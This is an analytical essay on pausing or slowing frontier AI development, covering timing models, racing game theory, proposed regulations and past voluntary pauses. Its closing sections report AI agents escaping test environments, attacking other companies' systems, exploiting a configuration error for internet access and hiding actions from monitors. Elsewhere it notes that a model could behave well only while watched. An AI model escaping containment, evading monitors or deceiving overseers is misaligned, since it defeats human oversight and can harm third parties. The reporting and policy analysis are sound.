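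more years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it goes well and the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or immediately if it is already lower. The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
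|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk is high and safety work progresses fairly slowly. If it progresses very slowly, waiting gains little, and if it progresses quickly, a short wait is enough.

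But the waits are short partly because Bostrom makes the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 1/40 a year. At that rate, 2.5% of people alive today will die in the next year, more than three times the share implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Most people are far from old age, so their deaths will come later. If we put the actual rate into his formula, the wait for an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The best wait would be a little shorter than 11 years, because death rates rise as today's population ages. With safety progress of 50% a year, the wait rises only from 2.6 to 4.4 years.

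Other assumptions can matter even more. If people value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait, and safety work makes no progress, the best choice at an initial risk of 50% changes from launching now to never launching. Bostrom notes that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would make a long delay much less harmful, since most people could expect to live through it.

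The choice to count only people alive today matters most. Bostrom doesn't claim that this is the right moral view, and he cites his own earlier work, which showed that very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations. Even among people alive today, many want their children and humanity to survive them, and some would not want to live for 1,400 years. Bostrom thinks family ties roughly cancel out, because old people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are matched by young people who would hurry for their grandparents'. This argument doesn't apply to the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

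### The best moment to stop

Both models depend on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which may depend on which AI systems researchers have to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the AI systems of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current systems give researchers an almost endless amount to learn, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

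In 2023, Nora Belrose made a related argument against any pause. According to *Pause For Thought*, she held that alignment research done before there were advanced models to test had led to dead ends that still confused the field. She also thought alignment was going fairly well, because developers had succeeded in getting models to refuse harmful requests. Her critics replied that a model could learn to behave well in front of people with power over it while keeping different goals. The attack by OpenAI's agents counts against her optimism, but it also supports her claim that researchers need advanced models, since weaker ones could not have carried it out.

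However, a halt would not take away the models that already exist. A few alignment researchers told Alexander in 2023 that they still had plenty to study in GPT-4. If there is much left to learn from current models, researchers could spend years on them without a stronger one. But they could not observe faults that appear only in more capable systems. PauseAI would address this by letting regulators approve certain larger training runs if developers can assure their safety, but safety may be hardest to assure for the runs from which researchers would learn most.

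Amodei's argument about 2023 also covers only technical research. Governments could have used a pause then to set up regulators and inspection methods, which the employees' statement describes as still missing three years later. They could have done much of this without a pause, but a pause would have given them more time before dangerous models arrived.

If researchers learn most from the strongest models, the best time to stop is just before AI becomes dangerous. Alexander calls this a surgical pause. Bostrom would wait even longer, until developers have a system with human-level general abilities but have not yet deployed it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" then, because researchers could test the actual system and use its abilities in their own work. They would solve the easiest problems first, so he thinks a pause of months or a few years would bring most of the benefit. In some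 of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development to reach this stage sooner.

It is hard to know when to halt, because developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a new model will have. A system capable of human-level research might also cause harm while its developer was still testing it. PauseAI would rather stop too early than too late, and cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to plan for the shortest plausible deadline. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would do more good.

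### Slowing down or stopping

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The first reason would not apply to a halt that bound everyone. The benefits are a good reason not to stop for ever, but they don't rule out a halt of a year or two, which might delay them no more than the slowdown he wants. His belief that developers can build AI safely does not by itself show how long they will need to learn how.

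In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei mainly about that length of time. The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The project favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international agreement. Under Amodei's slower pace, researchers would keep getting new models to study. A full halt would stop that, but it would also ensure that no new model goes badly wrong in the meantime. The better choice depends on whether researchers learn enough from each generation of models to make the next one safe.

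Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which proposes what Bostrom describes as an indefinite global ban on advanced AI, the computing facilities for it and research into better algorithms. They regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. If they are right, a delay that cut the risk from 99% to 90% would pass the break-even test even if it sacrificed nearly 90% of the future's value, because it would make survival ten times as likely. Bostrom adds that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

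PauseAI also wants an indefinite halt, lasting until there is broad consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely, and democratic approval. Elsewhere it requires AI to be "provably safe". If it means this literally, it demands far more than Jones or Bostrom would, since both would accept some remaining risk. Nobody has proved that a large neural network is safe, and doing so may be impossible.

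David Manheim, a participant in the 2023 debate, concluded that most of these differences were about predictions rather than values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed pausing, and most of the others were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. The formal models support him only in part, because people who share every prediction can still disagree about how much a longer life or a future generation is worth.

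### Power over who may build

Someone has to write the rules of a halt, inspect data centres and decide on exceptions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports outside evaluation of AI models but insists that a handful of entities must not control the technology. It also reports that David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives.

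A halt that bound everyone equally would not protect the leader for long, because its competitors could catch up. Exceptions are a bigger problem, because regulators who can approve larger training runs can choose who will have the best model. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would move AI development into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. PauseAI thinks that putting all AI development in one organisation would make it easier to control but create a single point of failure. It does not propose this, and would leave the question to multilateral discussion once a pause is in place. Someone would be in charge of approvals even without such an organisation.

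Power may also become concentrated without a halt. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, argued that AI centralises power by default, because a ruler or company could use it to replace people who might become disloyal. Stopping capability growth would delay that danger but would not remove the advantage of those who already have strong models.

Critics also fear that enforcement could lead to a global police state. Alexander thinks this worry is silly, since the usual problem with global treaties is that countries don't sign them or that they don't work. Matthew Barnett replied that a ban on AI can't allow any exceptions, because a ban in the United States achieves little if developers can train in Switzerland. How intrusive enforcement has to be depends largely on how long the halt lasts. For a few months, inspectors might only need to check that the largest data centres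 are idle. After decades of cheaper chips and better methods, people might be able to train dangerous models on laptops, and governments would then have to control ordinary computers.

### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett worried most that a temporary halt could become permanent. He pointed to the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, various bans on genetic engineering, and regulation so strict that the construction of nuclear power stations nearly ceased for decades. Bostrom suggests this could happen even if nobody intended it, because whenever the date for resuming approached, the people in charge would probably be healthy enough to benefit from waiting a little longer, and so would their successors.

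The break-even test can include the chance that a pause becomes permanent. In the example where delay costs 1% a year, pausing is only slightly better than not pausing, at 0.911 against 0.900. Even a small chance of permanence could cancel that advantage, depending on how good life would be without advanced AI. On Bostrom's life expectancies, a world that never builds it is worth 40/1,400, or about 3%, of one that succeeds, so pausing is worse if the chance of permanence is more than 1.3%. On Jones's scale, with γ at 2 and no medical gains, life today is worth 6/7 of the best possible, so pausing would still be better with a chance of up to about 21%.

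To keep a pause from becoming permanent, PauseAI proposes stating clearly in advance when development should resume. This helps only if developers can meet the conditions, and requiring proof of safety makes a permanent pause more likely. A fixed end date would protect better against permanence, but it would end the pause even if the safety work had failed. Alexander doubts that a halt could last forever, because it would become too hard to enforce once people could train advanced AI on a laptop. But he admits that people a century ago would have been surprised by how effectively California has banned building houses.

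### A plateau instead of a pause

A plateau would delay medical advances and economic growth just as a pause would, and leave safety researchers with only the models they already have. But nobody would have to enforce it, so nobody could use exemptions to favour one company or the military. Researchers could remain free to look for better methods, so a plateau could not become a permanent ban, although it might last a long time if they found no way past it.

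But nobody can choose when a plateau begins or how capable models will be by then. If it came before models could teach researchers much about alignment, Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 would apply to it too. If it came after models had become dangerous, it would only give people time to adapt. A pause can in principle begin at the level of capability where it is most useful, if someone recognises that level in time.

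The end of a plateau would also be harder to plan for than the end of a pause. A government can announce that a pause will last two years and plan safety research funding around that date. A plateau could end in a month or in ten years, whenever someone discovered a better method, and developers would have strong reason to look for one, perhaps at the expense of safety work. If chip production had continued to grow, developers would also have an overhang of computing power to use with the new method. Unless governments had prepared for this during the plateau, regulators would be unable to hold the method back until safety researchers had tested it.

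## Why one developer's pause does not restrain the others

If one company pauses alone, its rivals can still build the model it was afraid of. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this problem. They differ in only one number, but getting all the companies to pause takes penalties in the first model and mainly trust in the second.

### Two games

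Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, in arbitrary units that cover profit, safety and whatever else the developer cares about.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B pauses and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Even if A is certain that B will pause, A gains by racing, so promises and inspections don't help by themselves. A fine of more than 1 unit for racing would help, because pausing would then be better whatever the other developer did.

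Now lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. A still prefers to race if B races, but it prefers to pause if B pauses. If B pauses with probability q, pausing is worth 3q to A on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Pausing is better if

3q > 1 + q, which means q > 1/2

Two developers choosing whether to pause or race are in an assurance game. Once both have made the same choice, neither gains by changing it alone. Trust can therefore be enough to keep both paused, but they can also get stuck racing.

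*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that help AI companies cooperate, all of which appear in these games: more trust (q), a larger gain from cooperating (the 3), a smaller loss for whoever cooperates alone (the 0), a smaller prize for whoever defects alone (the 4 or 2), and a worse result if everyone defects (the 1). Small changes in the payoffs can greatly change how much trust A needs before it pauses. If racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 2, A needs to be two-thirds sure that B will pause. If racing alone is still worth 2 but pausing alone is worth 0.5 instead of 0, A needs to be only one-third sure.

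Trust is harder to establish among many developers. If developer A has four rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of pausing, the chance that all four pause is only 41%. If one rival racing is enough to make the pause fail, A will race even though it thinks each rival will probably pause.

### Which game fits AI

Which game a developer is in depends largely on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability x of a disaster that leaves everybody with 0. The payoff of 4 for racing alone is then worth 4(1 − x) on average, which is less than the payoff of 3 when both pause if x exceeds 25%. Two developers may have the same rivals and technology, but one that puts the risk at 10% is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 50% is in an assurance game and should pause if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above one-third.

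The researcher Katja Grace made a similar case in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay in TIME. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice under everyone, so each person may do best to walk. A company that builds a superintelligence it cannot control gains nothing by finishing first, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race at least keeps the weapons.

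Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman are more pessimistic in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI is safe. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus s finishes first. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures their enmity towards the winner, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

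Suppose that the leader's capability exceeds the next team's by Δ, and both teams know it. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. It will want to do this if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e, so the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), this limit is 0.2, and disaster has a probability of 80%. With e = 0.5, the limit is 0.4. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

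In this model, disaster generally becomes more likely when there are more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more knowledge of one another's capabilities. The last finding is a reason for caution about the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, because rivals can learn from them how close the race is as well as how dangerous the AI models may be.

The model has a single finish line, whereas real developers compete over successive generations of AI models, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each pauses until the other races, then races forever. Cheating brings a payoff of 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Pausing is at least as good as cheating if the chance of another round is at least one-third. If cheating can go undetected for two rounds, that chance must be at least 58%.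 The threat of retaliation does not deter a developer that believes the next model will decide the race, because it expects no later rounds.

Leaders of AI companies talk as if they were in an assurance game. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control to it. They also complain that they have to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, which would be very useful to know in an assurance game. But in both games a developer does better if its rival pauses, so it has a reason to say these things whether or not it means them.

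The companies probably disagree about the size of the risk, so they may have different incentives to pause. A single company that thinks the risk is 10% could break a pause that all the others would have kept. A common limit therefore needs penalties as well as inspections, unless every serious competitor is convinced of the danger.

### How close the developers are

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Other estimates of the Chinese gap are similar. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts it at about four to eight months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at nine months, adding two months to Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between public releases because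 American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

The gap would be wider if Chinese developers could not learn from American ones. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that have already worked, steal secrets, or wait until the same training tasks are cheaper to buy. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. It cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American companies have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation alone recovers about half of that lead. The 13-month figure is plausible, since effective compute that grows tenfold a year takes a little over 14 months to grow 16-fold.

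### What a lone pause can achieve

The leading developer can pause for as long as its lead lasts without letting anyone overtake it. If it is three months ahead, a pause delays the next level of capability by up to three months. A company in second place can't delay progress in this way, although its pause may ease the pressure on the leader to move quickly.

Amodei applies the same limit to countries. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down "will pull ahead."

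But if followers depend on the leader, they will slow down when it does. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American development halted, China would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than its current lag. ChinaTalk considers a milder case, in which American companies keep building but release each model six months later. Chinese developers would then wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

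Even a large cut in American compute might shorten the American lead by less than one would expect. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. American companies would lose about that much of their lead by giving up half their compute, and six and a half months by giving up three-quarters.

These estimates depend on how much Chinese developers can keep learning from American models. Anthropic reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If the defences hold, Chinese developers would lose less from an American pause, but they would also be further behind when it began. Programming will be the hardest skill to protect, because customers can see the files that a coding agent edits and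 the tests it runs.

Racing may also fail to preserve a lead because security is poor. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet keep their models safe from foreign intelligence services. If a company rushes to build a superhuman model, China may therefore steal it. A pause spent on improving security could leave the United States with a longer lead than racing would.

A lone pause can also set an example. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He finds that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic published its loss curve 12 days after OpenAI did.

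Copying such practices is far easier than stopping work, yet companies don't always copy them fully. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that evaluators have not received all the access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Google kept working, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the month in which Anthropic had planned to begin the training run it postponed.

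A pause also can't set an example unless rivals can see it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one. A rival that can't tell whether Anthropic has paused has no more reason to pause than it had before.

A voluntary pause can make it easier to pass a law requiring pauses, because it tests the procedure and shows that a company can survive pausing. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop future ones, and Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait longer.

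Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, suggests a way for a company to commit itself without accepting the worst result in the table. The company would pause once AI had doubled the pace of its progress in methods, unless strong safeguards were in place. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to this trigger, although Davidson measures the doubling against the pace of 2020–2023.

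Davidson's safeguards include a limit on how fast a company may advance and an outside body that must approve any rapid acceleration. Both would reassure rivals. Companies can now judge each other's progress roughly by their stocks of chips, but this measure will no longer work if AI speeds up the discovery of better methods. Davidson would let a company exceed the limit if it would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor." Without a neutral judge, however, each company may decide that its competitor is the less cautious one.

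A pause by the leading developer can therefore gain weeks or months, and a pause by the United States as a whole perhaps a year. Gaining several years would require a limit that also binds the followers.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

A coordinated pause, in which every company stops work when one company's model gets a dangerous test result, would remove much of the penalty for honestly reporting a danger, because the reporting company's rivals would lose time too.

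In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers stop training the model, withhold it from customers, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. They don't specify which models count as similar or how dangerous a result has to be to trigger a pause. No one can restrict a model whose weights are public, so participants would also have to agree not to publish the weights of frontier models.

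Besides public pressure or a contract, the scheme could rely on a single auditor that tests every company's models, or on a legal duty to test and pause. Whistleblowers could report a company that skipped the tests, or a third party could have the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings.

A company that knows a bad test result will stop its own work has a reason not to test thoroughly, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a reassuring result reflects a weak model or a weak test. Unlike a whistleblower, a common auditor can give every company's models the same tests. It also avoids the company's conflict of interest, as long as the companies it tests can't replace it.

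### A law for American developers

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises the five principles Amodei proposes for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies could not use a powerful new model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

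The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, compared with 26 under Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

To enforce the wait, evaluators would have to know what researchers were using each model for, because Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14-day rule and much research improves both safety and capability. Mowshowitz also doubts that audits would be very effective, because a company could follow the rules for a risk report and still leave out what matters. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

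In June, Anthropic had proposed a way to decide which companies such a law would cover. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, its rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, as fearing that the leading companies would write the rules and shut others out. The thresholds partly address this fear, since most start-ups would be exempt until they grew. They don't address his other complaint, that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off.

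The compute threshold would have to fall as methods improved. Anthropic wants to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace compute with a measure of capability.

### A common limit on loss

Pachocki proposes using pretraining loss as that measure. He would require companies to reach a monitoring milestone before they cross the limit, for example a successor to the current method, which looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought. Altman and Brockman propose a series of such thresholds. They also propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

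Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites similar gaps that Reuters found in Pachocki's post. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in the first reports that any other developer had agreed.

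A developer can measure loss throughout a training run and stop before it crosses the limit. Loss also falls as algorithms improve, which a limit on compute would miss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who prefers loss to compute alone for this reason, though he isn't sure that it is the right measure.

An auditor could compare companies by running each one's base model on a secret collection of text. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes instead of tokens would correct for differences in how the models split text. The auditor would need access to the base models, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

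Developers now want the lowest loss they can get, but under a limit, a company would benefit if its model looked worse than it was. It could leave out of the training data the kind of text it expected in the test, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the remaining compute into reinforcement learning, which raises capability without lowering loss. Enforcing the limit would therefore depend heavily on the "other evaluations" that Altman and Brockman want to use alongside loss.

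A waiting period slows all companies and roughly preserves their order, while a fixed limit lets those behind catch up. Companies that agree on the danger may still disagree about which is fair.

### Counting chips

A treaty on compute limits something inspectors can count. Few companies make advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. But the inspectors would have to be very thorough. The world has computing power equivalent to more than 15 million H100 chips, and Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s. Inspectors who accounted for 99.9% of that computing power would still miss the equivalent of about 15,000 H100s, almost enough for such a run.

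Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. The AI Futures Project suggests putting monitoring devices on the network cables inside data centres, or modifying the data centres so that they can run models but not train them. If governments wanted a treaty before this equipment was ready, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips. In their July statement, employees of the AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools.

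If a successful treaty later collapsed, it would leave a large overhang of chips. The AI Futures Project's Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence.

### Four options for the United States

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could slow its own companies now, with little preparation, and try to extend the limits to China later. It proposes four options, ordered roughly from simplest to most demanding, but would choose only one of the middle two.

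| Requirement | What auditors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | Where the compute goes | Companies could generate training data in advance, and researchers could still make models cheaper to run |
| At least 70% of compute serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Compute shares and publication | Most of the time gained comes before the most dangerous stage |
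| Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may assist AI research | What staff use each model for | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Each company keeps its estimated risk of catastrophe below a limit | The judgement of outside assessors | Companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a hostile government could misuse them |

The publication rule removes the need to separate safety research from capability research. A company could use its safety compute to improve its models, but its competitors could then read about the improvements it paid for. But researchers may avoid testing the company's most advanced methods, because they would have to reveal them. The proposal therefore starts at about 5% of compute and allows some exceptions.

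Unlike a limit on compute, the last option could reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But the group's example of a suitable limit, about a 1% risk of catastrophe per company each month, is very high. Three companies at that limit would together reach a 40% risk in about 17 months. The group considers a 40% risk achievable if the United States acts alone, compared with 75% if development continues at full speed. It stresses that its numbers are only examples and highly uncertain.

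### Competition law

Companies that agreed to slow down together could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements between competitors to limit what they produce are among the most suspect.

Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. A shared safety test would be easier to defend than an agreed release date, because courts are generally more tolerant of common technical standards.

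Alaga and Schuett suggest that an auditor could avoid some of these problems, because each company would deal with the auditor rather than with its competitors. But a court could still find that the companies had an agreement with each other if each had signed up only on the understanding that the others would too.

Companies may, however, lobby together for a law that orders each of them to pause, and under such a law they would need no agreement with one another. Congress could also exempt a safety agreement from competition law, and the Defense Production Act already protects some voluntary agreements that the government has approved. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

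### Washington, Beijing and enforcement

The US government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies agreed to establish safety standards, and Altman hopes that a discussion of perplexity can contribute to them. Amodei's five principles are still a proposal. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence.

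The US government has combined pressure on China with talks. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the US was taking a tougher line while Anthropic urged tighter export controls. In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the hotline and wants to coordinate with China on safety. He also wants to keep the export controls, because a longer lead would give American companies more time to slow down.

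Qian doubts that this time would ever seem long enough. People in Washington told her that stricter controls would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none could say clearly how far ahead the United States would have to be. A policy of getting further ahead first could therefore postpone pacing indefinitely. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China might well conclude that any agreement would only make its inferior position permanent.

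China's government proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation in 2025, which could reflect a wish for common limits or for more influence over the rules. It has more reason to accept a cap on capability than a freeze on compute. A cap set at a level that only American models have reached would not constrain China until it caught up, whereas a freeze would preserve its sixteenfold disadvantage in compute.

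In the United States, a regulator could make racing unprofitable, even in a prisoner's dilemma, by fining a company or blocking its model. Nobody has that authority over both the US and Chinese governments. Either government could punish a breach by imposing sanctions or resuming development, but only after discovering it. If inspectors took half a year to notice a secret training run, the other side might be unable to catch up, because the gap between the two countries is only 6 to 12 months.

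## What happened when developers were asked to stop, or did

The penalties, inspections and treaties that might enforce a pause are mostly still proposals. The record so far consists of one public request, which the developers ignored, and several short voluntary stoppages by companies, known largely from the companies' own accounts.

### The six-month letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the main developers, and that governments should impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including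 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

No major developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk had registered his own AI company in the month of the letter. In May, Google said at its developer conference that it was training Gemini. It released the model in December and presented it as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Meta released Llama 2 a week later.

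Yet someone who judged only by released models might have thought the pause had held. GPT-4 was still the strongest public model when the six months ended in September. Altman had told an audience at MIT in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, although he also said the letter lacked technical nuance. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so a model trained despite the letter could easily have appeared after the six months ended, as Gemini did. The letter did not explain how anyone would check training runs.

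### Anthropic's changed promise

In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures to handle. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

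The change is defensible because a company without a lead can't delay a capability that its rival is about to reach. But the new policy gives no assurance in a close race, when people would most want it. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and outsiders can only estimate that lead from released models.

Anthropic never announced a training pause under the old promise, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise if doing so had seriously hurt the company. In June 2026 it offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches, a blog by a programmer who uses Anthropic's products, called this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

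### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI stopped some work in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could restart. OpenAI described these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

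OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued (Fortune, 2026). A second reason for caution was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks without human guidance. Many jobs involving Astra stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

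OpenAI's attitude to speed had not changed much. At the briefing on the pause, Pachocki spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and prepare for similar developments elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI had meant to release the model, so they can't tell how long the pause delayed it.

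The new safeguards may have slowed OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If a developer had that overhead on all its work, it would get about 17% less done with the same chips. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein's team estimates, that developer would be about a month behind its old schedule. OpenAI loses less than this because it monitors only some of its work, but the loss continues after the pause has ended.

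### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which quotes the company's statement. On 1 October, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

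Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses, moving between its systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network and improved its ability to shut agents down. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This gives some reassurance about easy escapes, but a capable agent might manage a difficult one.

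OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public had no way of knowing for 22 days, twice as long as the pause itself, that training had resumed. A rival that had held back out of solidarity would have kept waiting after OpenAI had restarted.

Outside checks were also limited, and OpenAI itself decided that it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

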